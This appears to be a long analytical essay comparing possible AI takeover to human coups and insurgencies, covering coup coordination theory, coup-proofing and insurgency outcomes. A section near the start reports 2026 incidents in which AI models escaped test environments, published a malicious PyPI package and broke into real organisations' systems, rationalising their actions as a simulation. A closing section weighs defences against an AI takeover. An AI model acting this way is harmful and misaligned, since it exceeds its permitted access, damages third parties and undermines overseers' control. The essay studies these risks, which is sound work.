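These two views are compatible if the visible failures come early. Titotal's conclusion depends on the least competent plotter, and Carlsmith's on how the most competent ones change over time. But early failures require systems that can conceive of a takeover and still misjudge it badly, and we don't know how long AI development will keep producing such systems.

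People would also need to learn something about later systems from early failures. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning. Any disaster that humans survived would therefore involve a much weaker AI, and developers might conclude that the solution was to build a smarter one. However, titotal thinks people might laugh off one clumsy attack but not a series of increasingly serious ones.

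### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems without permission. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a fuller analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

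In all four incidents, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information by hacking a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but the test's builders had left a connection open by mistake. The four models behaved differently once they were online:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
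- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional one.
- An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and could not.

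Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often called their surroundings a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

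None of this looks much like a coup attempt. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other AI systems or tried to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address, which it needed to upload the package. A system deliberately seeking power would have good reason to keep the access it gained and to conceal it. These models took control of computers to finish a task, without weighing a future in power against a peaceful alternative. The incidents therefore provide no estimate of the threshold at which an AI system would attempt a takeover, and it would be wrong to count them as four failed attempts.

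They are better evidence about two of the ingredients. Inhibitions against harming outsiders gave way during a long task, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. A very capable model also misjudged its situation badly, as titotal's argument requires, though it was wrong about whether the internet was real, not about its chances of defeating humanity. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

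The absence of plotting in these cases is also weak evidence that no model would plot. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and found no other incident as serious. That search could catch a reckless model, but not one that saw an opportunity, judged its chances too low and followed its instructions.

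## Why do some coups gather support within hours while others collapse?

Coup plotters usually start with the support of only a small part of the armed forces, so whether they win depends largely on what the rest do over the next few hours or days. Some coups gain units so quickly that hardly anyone fires a shot, while others lose even the units they began with. Researchers have explained the difference by treating a coup as a battle, as a vote among officers, or as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

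### A battle won by surprise

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of his 1968 handbook, compares a coup to a missile strike because nobody can correct serious mistakes once it has begun. Unlike a general at war, who can hold back reserves and change tactics, plotters must commit all their forces to one decisive engagement, since any they hold back will be useless later.

Much of Luttwak's advice is about protecting surprise. Each team learns early what equipment it will need, but learns its target only when it receives the signal to move. The plotters alert each team separately, so that all of them cross the edge of the capital at the same moment. If one team entered two hours before the rest, the defenders would have two hours to prepare. The teams have no headquarters, because having one would give the government a target. For a while, the government can't tell whether it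 faces a coup, a mutiny or an invasion.

The plotters only need to immobilise the loyal forces for a few hours, and Luttwak recommends using roadblocks to do this. At a roadblock, an officer leading a loyal column meets soldiers in the same uniform who also say they are obeying orders. The officer's own orders have probably come by an unusual route from an unfamiliar superior, so they may look less legitimate than the soldiers'. The officer will probably ask superiors for clarification, but if the coup is going to plan, those superiors are under arrest or have decided to stay neutral.

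Even in this account, force works mainly by persuasion. Luttwak adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much.

### A vote among officers

If a coup depends on persuasion, perhaps the plotters win when enough officers agree with them. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian of Nazi Germany describes the July 1944 plot as the country's last vote, in which only the generals took part and nearly all sided with Hitler.

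The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejected both accounts in *Seizing Power* (2014). He drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and, according to the Naval War College's *Naunihal Singh*, 300 hours of interviews. Under the book's definition of success, as quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), a coup must pass the seven-day test and produce a substantively different government.

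Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They said they joined the side that seemed more likely to win, for their own sake and to protect their soldiers. Officers have some reason to say this afterwards, since protecting their troops is easier to defend than wanting to overthrow the government. But their account fits the fact that few people die in most coups.

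### The coordination game

Singh, quoted in Good Authority, defines coordination games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". The book uses a version called the "battle of the sexes", named after a couple who prefer different evenings out but would both rather go out together than separately.

Suppose an officer prefers the government to the plotters. If the whole army stays loyal, the outcome is worth 3 to the officer. If the whole army joins the coup, it is worth 2, which is disappointing but bearable. If the officer's unit ends up on the opposite side from the rest, the result is defeat or civil war, worth 0. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the others will join the coup. Joining is worth 2p and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − p), so the officer should join if

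p > 3/5.

For an officer who prefers the plotters, the 3 and the 2 swap, and the threshold falls from 3/5 to 2/5. The two officers take different sides only if they think the coup's chance of success is between 40% and 60%. Above that range both join the coup, and below it both defend the government, regardless of which side they prefer.

The result depends on these numbers, which are only illustrative. If the officer valued the government's survival at 10 and the coup's success at 1, the threshold would be about 91%, and political beliefs would matter in most situations. Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's book also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that the model requires officers to care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs. That is plausible if the officers trained together and see little difference between rulers, but less so if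 the sides expect to kill each other afterwards.

### Broadcasts and generals

If expectations decide the outcome, plotters should try to control them. Singh calls this "making a fact". In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, recorded soon after the Turkish attempt of 2016, Singh said plotters should seize the main stations, shut down the rest and announce that they have already succeeded. The announcement is usually premature, but it becomes true if the commanders of key units believe it, because they will then support the plotters and help suppress resistance.

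A broadcast also creates common knowledge, meaning every officer hears the claim and knows the others have heard it too. An officer who gets the claim in a private message can't tell who else has received it. For this reason, Singh doubted that Twitter could yet replace television in a coup.

Senior officers are better placed to make such claims. They have connections throughout the army. A general who appears on screen also risks a great deal, so viewers infer he expects to win. This could explain why, as we saw earlier, attempts by elite officers succeed far more often than those by combat officers.

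According to Sutton, Singh's statistical case rests on only two correlations, one with the plotters' rank and one with the outcomes of earlier coups. Sutton notes that generals may simply have more troops and weapons. Singh argues that a country's past successes lead officers to expect another. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz replies that officers may well blame past failures on the people who led them, and judge a respected new leader afresh. The statistics are compatible with Singh's theory but do little to separate the effect of expectations from that of force, so the argument depends mainly on the case studies.

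### Ten units and one small difference

The same reasoning explains how similar coups can end in opposite ways. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter used a crowd of 100 potential rioters, but ten army units will do. Suppose their thresholds are

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

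The unit with threshold 0 rebels alone. The unit with threshold 1 sees one rebel and joins, which brings in the unit with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined. This is a cascade, a process in which each new supporter makes it safer or more attractive for the next to join. Now change a single threshold from 1 to 2:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The first unit rebels as before, but no other unit will join a single rebel, so the coup ends with one unit. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. In general, a cascade reaches everyone only if, at every stage, more units are willing to act than are already acting.

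Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, though the two crowds are identical except for one person. Likewise, a coup attempt that collapses with hardly any support doesn't prove that the government was safe.

A bluff could revive the stalled coup in this example. If the first unit persuades everyone that a second has joined, both units with threshold 2 will join, making the false claim true. There are then three rebels, and the cascade continues until there are ten. A government can likewise stop a cascade by convincing the next unit in line that nobody is following.

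Real cascades may be less fragile than this. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) repeated the exercise with simulated people who sometimes act before their threshold is met or fail to act afterwards. Even a little randomness made the outcome much more predictable, because somebody would eventually join early and close the gap. The effect is stronger in larger groups, though, and the simulated people can change their minds repeatedly. In a coup that depends on ten units and one night, there is much less time for a gap to close by chance.

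### Four coups that failed

Four failures show how support can drain away, although without successful coups for comparison they can't show which of the plotters' mistakes mattered most.

On 26 February 1936, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt in Tokyo. They assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. According to Orbach, the army leadership seemed divided on the first day. For a few hours the rebels' sympathisers were the stronger group, and some undecided officers considered joining them. But after the first killings, the young rebel officers almost froze whenever they met a senior officer, and they wasted the advantage of surprise.

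When the emperor heard of the revolt, he ordered his generals to put it down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The rebels' senior allies then withdrew their support. On the third and fourth days, the whole army turned against the rebels, whose soldiers deserted. The army took that long only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the middle of the capital.

On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize the state. In the early afternoon, while it was still unclear whether he was dead, the conspirators told other officers that the entire army had joined them, and many were inclined to believe it. But the conspirators had failed to capture the radio stations. In the late afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced by radio that Hitler was alive, and even people who had supported the coup earlier began to desert. The conspirators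 kept claiming that the army was behind them, but with Hitler alive the claim was no longer credible.

**Moscow, August 1991.** The hardliners who deposed Gorbachev for three days had much more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. But they failed to silence Yeltsin's side, which spread the story that the junta was a group of decrepit old generals whose soldiers were leaving in large numbers. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, this misinformation persuaded the junta too. Its members became almost certain that their troops would disobey, cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and lost control soon afterwards.

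Rabinowitz calls this the least likely case for a coup to fail, because all the senior officers supported it. However, Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) reports that Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, declared that his service would oppose the coup. This deprived the plotters of the transport planes they needed to move troops around an enormous country. Luttwak would recognise this kind of military weakness, but unlike Singh's account, it doesn't explain why the junta gave up an attack it had already prepared in Moscow.

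**Turkey, July 2016.** Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, give enough detail to follow this attempt almost hour by hour.

| Time, 15–16 July | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10 p.m. | Jets fly over Ankara, tanks stop traffic on Istanbul's bridges, and soldiers raid military headquarters and communications sites. |
| Within half an hour of the first news | The ruling party's office in Mamak, a district of Ankara, contacts 105,000 members. Thousands of people block the gate of the local army base, and its tanks never get out. |
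| About 11 p.m. | The prime minister calls the operation an insurrection on live television. |
| Just after midnight | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appears on CNN Türk through a FaceTime call and asks people to go into the streets. Mosques across the country repeat the call. |
| Early hours | The plotters attack parliament and the intelligence agency, and raid Erdoğan's hotel after he has left. |
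| Early morning | Most of the armed forces have clearly not joined. Hundreds of soldiers surrender. |

The plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt began with the advantage of surprise. According to an early account, MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016), the president, cabinet, intelligence services and police learned of the plot only once it was under way. The plotters lost most of this advantage within about two hours.

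The plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt also tried to make the coup look like an accomplished fact. Esen and Gumuscu report that the plotters telephoned two opposition parties from the office of the chief of the general staff and said that the orders came through the normal chain of command. But they were holding the chief prisoner, and the other top commanders had refused to support them. All three opposition parties in parliament denounced the coup, although they had long accused Erdoğan of authoritarian rule. Some soldiers gave up their weapons to avoid shooting civilians, but others shot civilians or ran them over with tanks. The dead included 173 civilians, 62 police officers and 5 soldiers who opposed the coup.

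Each theory has an explanation for this failure. In an article carried by Onmanorama, Luttwak argues that the plotters broke the first rule of a coup, which is to seize or kill the head of government before doing anything else. DW's *Coup failure* suggests that the outcome might have been different if the helicopter team sent to find Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. RUSI, a British defence think tank, blames the lack of an effective political or communications plan to accompany the military operation. Capturing Erdoğan at ten o'clock would have removed both the government's leader and its most effective broadcaster, so we can't tell from this case which loss would have mattered more.

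### Which parts of Singh's theory survive?

Orbach accepts the coordination theory in general but thinks several of Singh's conclusions go too far. One of Orbach's objections is that Singh's cases start in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and that seven of the eight cases studied in detail come from Ghana. This is a fair reason to doubt the details, but the two older coups that Orbach adds also turned when officers changed their minds about who would win, so they broaden the evidence for the theory's central claim.

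They count more against Singh's view that ideology doesn't matter. In 1944 both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow their generals against Hitler while he was alive. Anderson makes the related point that a coup in a country used to bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one that breaks with a long tradition of legitimate government.

This is consistent with the game if ideology affects what officers expect each other to do. An officer who privately despised Hitler still had to consider how loyal everyone else was. But if ideology does affect expectations, plotters can't create whatever expectations they want with a confident broadcast, because their audience already has firm ideas about what other people will do.

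Orbach also uses the Japanese emperor to challenge Singh's claim that civilians hardly matter. Singh had already made an exception for civilians with strong influence over officers, and the emperor was an extreme example. A head of state can evidently reverse expectations as well as a general can. In the radio interview, Singh credited King Juan Carlos of Spain with defeating the 1981 coup through a single television broadcast, which the king made in military uniform.

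The advice about broadcasting has held up less well. Luttwak's 2016 preface says that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a dozen stations and social media have made them all less important. Orbach argues that the Turkish plotters followed Singh's advice by capturing a major television station, and that it didn't help them.

Singh disagrees about what the plotters did, pointing out that they left CNN Türk on the air until Erdoğan had spoken and had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement instead of showing a leader's face. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any failed coup can be blamed on either the lack of a broadcast or a bad one.

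A better test is Ghana in 1967, where plotters controlled the messages and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty outweighed messaging in this case, which is hard to read any other way.

Turkey also casts doubt on Singh's claim that street protest rarely stops a coup. Esen and Gumuscu think the crowds damaged the plotters' morale and may have persuaded cautious officers not to join. The crowds and their allies also physically blocked the plotters. In Istanbul alone, local authorities used 6,000 trucks and earthmovers to close roads and helipads.

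But crowds can help plotters too. In the model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, protests against a ruler publicly signal to the elite that others are discontented, which makes a coup easier to coordinate. Whichever side it supports, a visible crowd changes what officers expect of each other. Esen and Gumuscu add that the Turkish attempt was weak from the start because mid-level officers led it, and that nobody can know how it would have gone if more senior officers had. The Turkish case shows that protest can matter, but not that it would stop a coup backed by the high command.

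Most officers still watch each other, and each side still needs to convince them early that it is winning. Orbach expects future plotters, unable to silence their opponents, to do this by finding allies in the media beforehand and making the other side's news look false. Coups would then resemble election campaigns more than Singh allows.

### What plotters gain by moving first

Plotters who move first choose the moment, and for a short time they know more than anyone else about who is on which side. They can arrest people who don't yet know they need to hide, and tell undecided officers that the coup is winning before the government can reply. This advantage lasts until someone credible contradicts them in public. That took an afternoon in Germany and about two hours in Turkey.

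A partial success helps plotters only while others expect more to follow. The Tokyo rebels still occupied part of the capital when the army turned on them, and the Soviet junta still had the stronger forces when it called off its attack. If the next units hold back, the plotters' position starts to look like a trap, and early supporters have a reason to leave before the government punishes them.

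Luttwak describes how a plot can similarly gain and then lose support before the coup begins. While the plot seems to be making progress, each recruit makes the next easier to win. If nothing happens, people drift into neutrality or opposition, and anyone who has heard of the plot might report it. Luttwak therefore advises plotters to strike as soon as they have won over enough of the army and police, even if waiting might bring a better opportunity, such as the leader's absence from the capital.

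## What makes a government hard to seize?

Rulers who fear a coup can make one harder to organise, or make sure that somebody will fight back. Political scientists call these measures coup-proofing. Many of them work, but most also weaken or anger the army, and some may provoke coups.

Authoritarian rulers have good reason to accept these costs. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, looked at more than 500 leaders who lost office by irregular means. Coups removed more of them than all other means combined, and over five times as many as rebellions did.

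### Rival armed forces

Counterbalancing means dividing the state's armed power among several organisations, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia alongside the regular army. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that the extra forces must report to the government separately from the military chain of command. A general who joins a coup then can't order those forces to join.

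A second armed force with its own commander could hinder coup plotters in two ways. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so they have trouble arranging a coup in advance without attracting suspicion. Members of the second force also have a reason to resist a coup, because the new rulers might see them as a threat and disband them.

*Mapping coercive institutions* (2021) describes De Bruin's records of 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. The study also examined 16 attempts in detail and concluded that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, not by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. Twelve of the 16 attempts failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*,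 a review of De Bruin's later book.

But De Bruin did not find that counterbalancing reduces the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Capozza's model predicts the opposite, with fewer attempts and much the same success rate. Resentment may explain the difference. If a new force threatens the army's money and status, officers have more to lose by doing nothing and may accept a lower chance of success. Or the threat of a coup may come before the new force, since rulers who sense a coup coming are more likely to create one. According to the review, De Bruin can't rule this out.

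Researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts. An earlier study by Powell, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, found, using data from 1961 to 2000, that it does, as does giving the army more resources. The economist Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

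The kind of force a ruler creates may matter. In De Bruin's data, new militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police have no clear effect. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, while Mali's Modibo Keita built up a militia and was overthrown. But Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah was also overthrown, and he had created a presidential guard.

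Armed rivals also make a failed coup more dangerous for everyone else. De Bruin contrasts the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which escalated into civil war. Soldiers who resist a coup may save the government, but their resistance can start a war if neither side wins quickly.

### Guards, rotation, purges and informers

A well-armed guard near the ruler makes it much harder for plotters to capture him in the first hour. Rulers often strengthen such a guard at the army's expense. Saddam Hussein moved skilled soldiers from the Iraqi army into the Republican Guard, and Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone disarmed the army while building up his own security unit. But the guard's commander is better placed than anyone to seize the ruler. In 2023, General Tchiani overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, whose presidential guard he commanded.

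Other measures make it harder for officers to trust each other. Frequent rotation prevents them from forming close ties with their troops, so a plotter can't be sure that his unit will follow him. Purges remove suspected plotters and let rulers give their posts to loyal officers. Informers make it risky to recruit anyone, so plotters have to keep their circle small, which leaves them unsure how much support they would have.

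An army needs the same trust to fight well. From 2007, Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, took personal control of the special forces and made the regular army politically loyal. Commanders who knew their areas lost their posts to men who did not, and in 2010 Maliki purged dozens of experienced intelligence officers. Powell cites reports that up to 30,000 Iraqi soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters in 2014. Maliki had expanded the special forces from about 4,500 to 10,000, but that August he deployed elite troops around Baghdad to protect his position.

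Hussein had made the opposite choice in 1986, during the war with Iran. Until then, he had limited his army's training, restricted communication between officers and had an intelligence service watch them. When Iranian troops came within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad, he reversed nearly all of this. He gave most of the Republican Guard advanced training, stopped rotating its officers and sent it to fight, keeping only a smaller special guard in the capital. The Republican Guard proved quite effective.

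The comparison suggests that much of the weakness comes from rulers' reluctance to send their best troops away. Powell tested this on authoritarian governments between 1971 and 2011. Heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher risk of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but made no difference when the risk of a coup was low.

Purges can also turn would-be plotters into insurgents. Powell cites Philip Roessler's finding that expelling an ethnic group from government makes the group less likely to attempt a coup but more likely to form an insurgency. Expelled officials take their skills and foreign contacts with them.

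### Why armies with more tanks attempt fewer coups

*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) found that countries with more mechanised armies were less likely to experience coup attempts, even though tanks help plotters seize a capital. The study compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers with coup attempts from 1979 to 2019. It covered 6,153 country-years, of which 155 (2.5%) had at least one attempt. The predicted risk of an attempt in a given year fell from 3.5% at a low level of mechanisation to 1.8% at a level higher than about three-quarters of the sample.

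Tanks may help protect a government from coups because they make failed coordination more dangerous. If plotters misjudge how many units will join them, armoured units may fight each other in the middle of a city. Tanks also tend to be based outside the capital, so loyal forces can see them coming and block their way. Senior officers know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, which makes it harder for plotters to bluff about their strength.

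By the earlier formula, if tanks make failure twice as bad for the plotters, those who would have acted on a 50% chance of success now need a 67% chance.

Once a coup has begun, tanks affect other officers differently. Suppose the officer in the earlier coordination game who preferred the government gets a payoff of −5 instead of 0 for ending up on the opposite side from the rest of the army. The threshold for joining the coup then drops from 60% to 53%, because the officer has more reason to be on the same side as everyone else, whichever side that is. On this reasoning, tanks should do more to deter coups than to defeat them once they start. This fits the evidence from Choulis and colleagues, who studied coup attempts and not their outcomes.

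Another explanation is that officers with expensive equipment are happier with the government. Choulis and colleagues found that the effect remains when they account for total military spending, so a larger budget alone doesn't explain it. But this test can't rule out that officers value tanks more than other things the money could buy. Choulis and colleagues also cite evidence that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, so a government that buys tanks may lower its risk of a coup but raise its risk of losing to an insurgency.

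### Nigeria, Benin and Niger

Three recent cases show governments stopping a coup at different stages. In Nigeria, the authorities arrested the alleged plotters before they could act. Premium Times' *Nigeria* (2026) summarises a 16-part investigation based on about 7,400 pages of official records, including suspects' statements, bank records and messages. Investigators identified the main organiser as Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, who had twice failed to win promotion to brigadier general. He told them he had revived a movement to change the government partly because of this disappointment, and partly because of insecurity, corruption and soldiers' poor conditions.

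The plot seems to have been losing support already. One participant came to regard Ma'aji as a "joker" because he had not delivered the logistics. On 29 September 2025, the army arrested him when he arrived at the barracks, where he said he had been told to meet the army chief about his promotion. The army's power over careers had helped give him a grievance, but if his account is true, it also let his superiors arrest him without a fight.

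The plotters in Benin got much further. On 7 December 2025, according to UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), soldiers attacked President Patrice Talon's residence and briefly took over the state broadcaster. They announced on television that they had removed Talon, dissolved the state's institutions and suspended the constitution. By mid-morning, the government said loyal forces had retaken the main sites, including the station.

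DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) credits the presidential guard and Benin's regional partners with stopping the coup attempt in Benin. Nigeria sent air and ground support at Benin's request, and France and a task force from ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, also helped. The plotters' broadcast therefore failed to create the impression that they had won, and the president remained free and could call on foreign troops. We can't tell whether the guard would have been enough without foreign help. Beverly Ochieng, a security analyst interviewed by DW, thinks that quick action could also have defeated the 2023 coup in Niger, where West African governments took too long to decide.

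On 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers in Niger seized Base 101, an air base at the capital's airport, and attacked the presidential palace and national television. The presidential guard held the palace but struggled elsewhere. In RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), the researcher Yvan Guichaoua says the guard was well equipped and too strong for the attackers at the palace. The situation at the television station was less clear. There were rumours that some army units might change sides, and many people were waiting to see who would win.

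An analyst quoted in Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta, how Russian forces intervened* (2026) said the mutineers at the air base outnumbered the guards sent to retake it. The mutineers held out for hours until Russia's Africa Corps, which has an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, intervened on the ground and from the air. Analysts in ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) thought the fight could have gone either way until then.

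Such a small force could matter because it was outside the contest for the army's loyalty. Nigerien officers had to guess what their fellow officers would do and might hesitate to fire on them, while the Russians had much less reason to do either. But the rescue left Tchiani more dependent on Russia, and he still had to worry about his own army. DW's *Niger* (2026) reports that he dismissed the army chief two weeks later.

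Niger also shows how protecting a ruler can create new enemies. Some of the mutineers came from areas with heavy jihadist violence, and one theory is that they resented other parts of the army that seemed safer and more privileged. Ben Hammou notes in allAfrica that officers with personal ties to Tchiani had risen to sensitive posts, while soldiers at the front had little say in how the army fought the war. In 2025, soldiers at one garrison mutinied over their living conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

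### Why established democracies see so few attempts

Democratic leaders use coup-proofing less than dictators do, yet they face fewer coup attempts. The results of Choulis and colleagues imply that the odds of an attempt in a full democracy are about half those in an autocracy with similar wealth, population, military spending, mechanisation and time since its last coup. Something other than wealth and military resources therefore seems to protect democracies.

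A government is probably harder to seize when its army stays out of politics. In LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, the military's influence over the government was by far the strongest predictor of a coup. A coup in the previous five years was associated with a risk about ten percentage points higher. De Bruin says that the US armed forces have internalised a norm against intervening in politics. Such a norm also leads officers to expect others to refuse to join a plot, which gives even sympathisers a reason to refuse.

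Established democracies face few coup attempts, but this is partly a selection effect, since a long time without a coup is part of why we call a democracy established. Benin had five successful coups between 1960 and 1972 but has had none since its transition to democracy in 1990. UNDP attributes the failure of the 2025 coup attempt there partly to stronger institutions than those of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, where coups succeeded that year. That may be right, but three countries are too few to separate the effect of institutions from that of foreign troops. Several of Benin's democratic indicators had also been falling before the attempt, so any protection that institutions provide can weaken.

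### Which defences could work against AI systems?

Some of these defences have counterparts against AI systems. Governments and companies can divide authority so that no single system controls everything it would need for a takeover. People can keep independent physical control of weapons, power supplies and computers, and allies whose systems are not involved can step in. But De Bruin's results suggest that rival forces help mainly because they have their own reasons to resist, and two copies of the same AI model might not have such reasons. Promotions, purges, pay and norms against intervening depend on human loyalty and ambition. They could discourage people from helping an AI system, but we can't assume that they would restrain the system itself.

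## How often do insurgents win, and why do they last so long?

Insurgents fight a government from outside, so they can rarely seize power overnight as coup plotters do. The median insurgency lasts about ten years. Insurgents have won between a third and three-fifths of the completed conflicts on the main modern lists, depending on how researchers treat mixed outcomes and colonial wars. A new rebel group has much worse odds, because most groups collapse too early to appear on these lists.

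### Wins, losses and mixed outcomes

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a study by the American research organisation RAND, covers 89 insurgencies. Connable and Libicki started with an existing list of 127 conflicts, dropped some and added more recent ones. In 2006, RAND researchers judged how each conflict had ended. Governments had won 28 (31%) and insurgents 26 (29%). Another 19 (21%) had mixed outcomes, in which neither side got everything it wanted, and 16 were still going on. Insurgents had therefore won 36% of the conflicts that had ended, and 48% of those with a clear winner.

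According to RAND's summary of the study, even weak insurgencies won half of their decided conflicts, helped in some cases by the government's weakness or ineptitude.

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013), by Paul and colleagues, covers 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. It counts each mixed outcome as a win for whichever side did better. Governments won 29 of the 71 (41%). Paul and colleagues then excluded one conflict with an unclear outcome and eleven in which they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the result. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59 (47%).

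Both datasets are now old. At least two of the insurgencies under way in 2006 have since ended. Sri Lanka's government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, report that states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but became less and less likely to do so in the twentieth. They attribute the decline mainly to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War, because mechanised forces are worse at gathering information from local people. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, disputes explanations based on how armies are organised or how deadly insurgents have become, and looks for the origins of the decline in colonial history. Governments won only one of the twelve conflicts that Paul and colleagues set aside. This seems to support MacDonald, but the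 low success rate is partly a result of how the conflicts were selected, since Paul and colleagues chose most of them because they thought history was against the government.

### Ten years of fighting

The table shows how many of Connable and Libicki's 89 insurgencies lasted at least ten or twenty years.

| Length | Government won | Insurgents won | Mixed outcome | Still going in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
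| Any | 28 | 26 | 19 | 16 |
| At least 10 years | 17 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| At least 20 years | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

About half of the insurgencies lasted at least ten years, and one in five lasted at least twenty. Among those that reached twenty years and had a clear winner, governments won seven and insurgents won three. Ten cases are too few to prove that governments become more likely to win as a conflict goes on, but they count against the popular idea that insurgents win simply by holding out. Paul and colleagues found that government victories took a median of 11 years and insurgent victories just under eight. The 71 conflicts they studied lasted between three months and 35 years.

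Part of the difference comes from how the wars end. When insurgents are winning, officials and commanders abandon the government faster and faster, much like the cascades that decide coups. In March 1992, General Abdul Rashid Dostum changed sides with his entire militia, which fatally weakened the Afghan government. When a government is winning, the violence usually fades slowly. An insurgency that turns against the rebels at around ten years typically lasts until its sixteenth year. Some insurgencies also return after they seem to have ended. Peru defeated the Shining Path guerrillas in 1992, but they re-emerged about ten years later.

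Early rebel success often didn't last. Paul and colleagues divided each conflict into phases and recorded who had the upper hand at the end of each one. In 20 of the 29 conflicts that governments won, the rebels were ahead at the end of at least one phase. This is evidence against the view that a partial success usually grows until nobody can stop it. However, the figure covers only conflicts that governments won, so we can't use it to estimate how likely rebels are to lose once they are ahead.

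The recoveries were also slow. Once a government was doing more things right than wrong on the study's scorecard, it took a median of nearly six more years to win. That may be longer than governments would have against a fast-improving AI system.

### The failures that nobody recorded

Researchers usually don't notice a rebel group until it has killed people, because the main conflict datasets include a conflict only after news media have reported at least 25 battle deaths in one year. In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), Lewis tried to find every rebel group that formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that failed almost at once.

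Lewis found 16 rebel groups. Twelve could not hold a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or drove them across a border. The other four became viable. *Initiating Insurgency*, a research poster on the same groups, defines a viable group as one that keeps a base in the country for three months with at least 100 troops. None of the 16 took control of the state. Of two widely used datasets, the one from Uppsala University and PRIO includes seven of the groups, and Correlates of War includes one.

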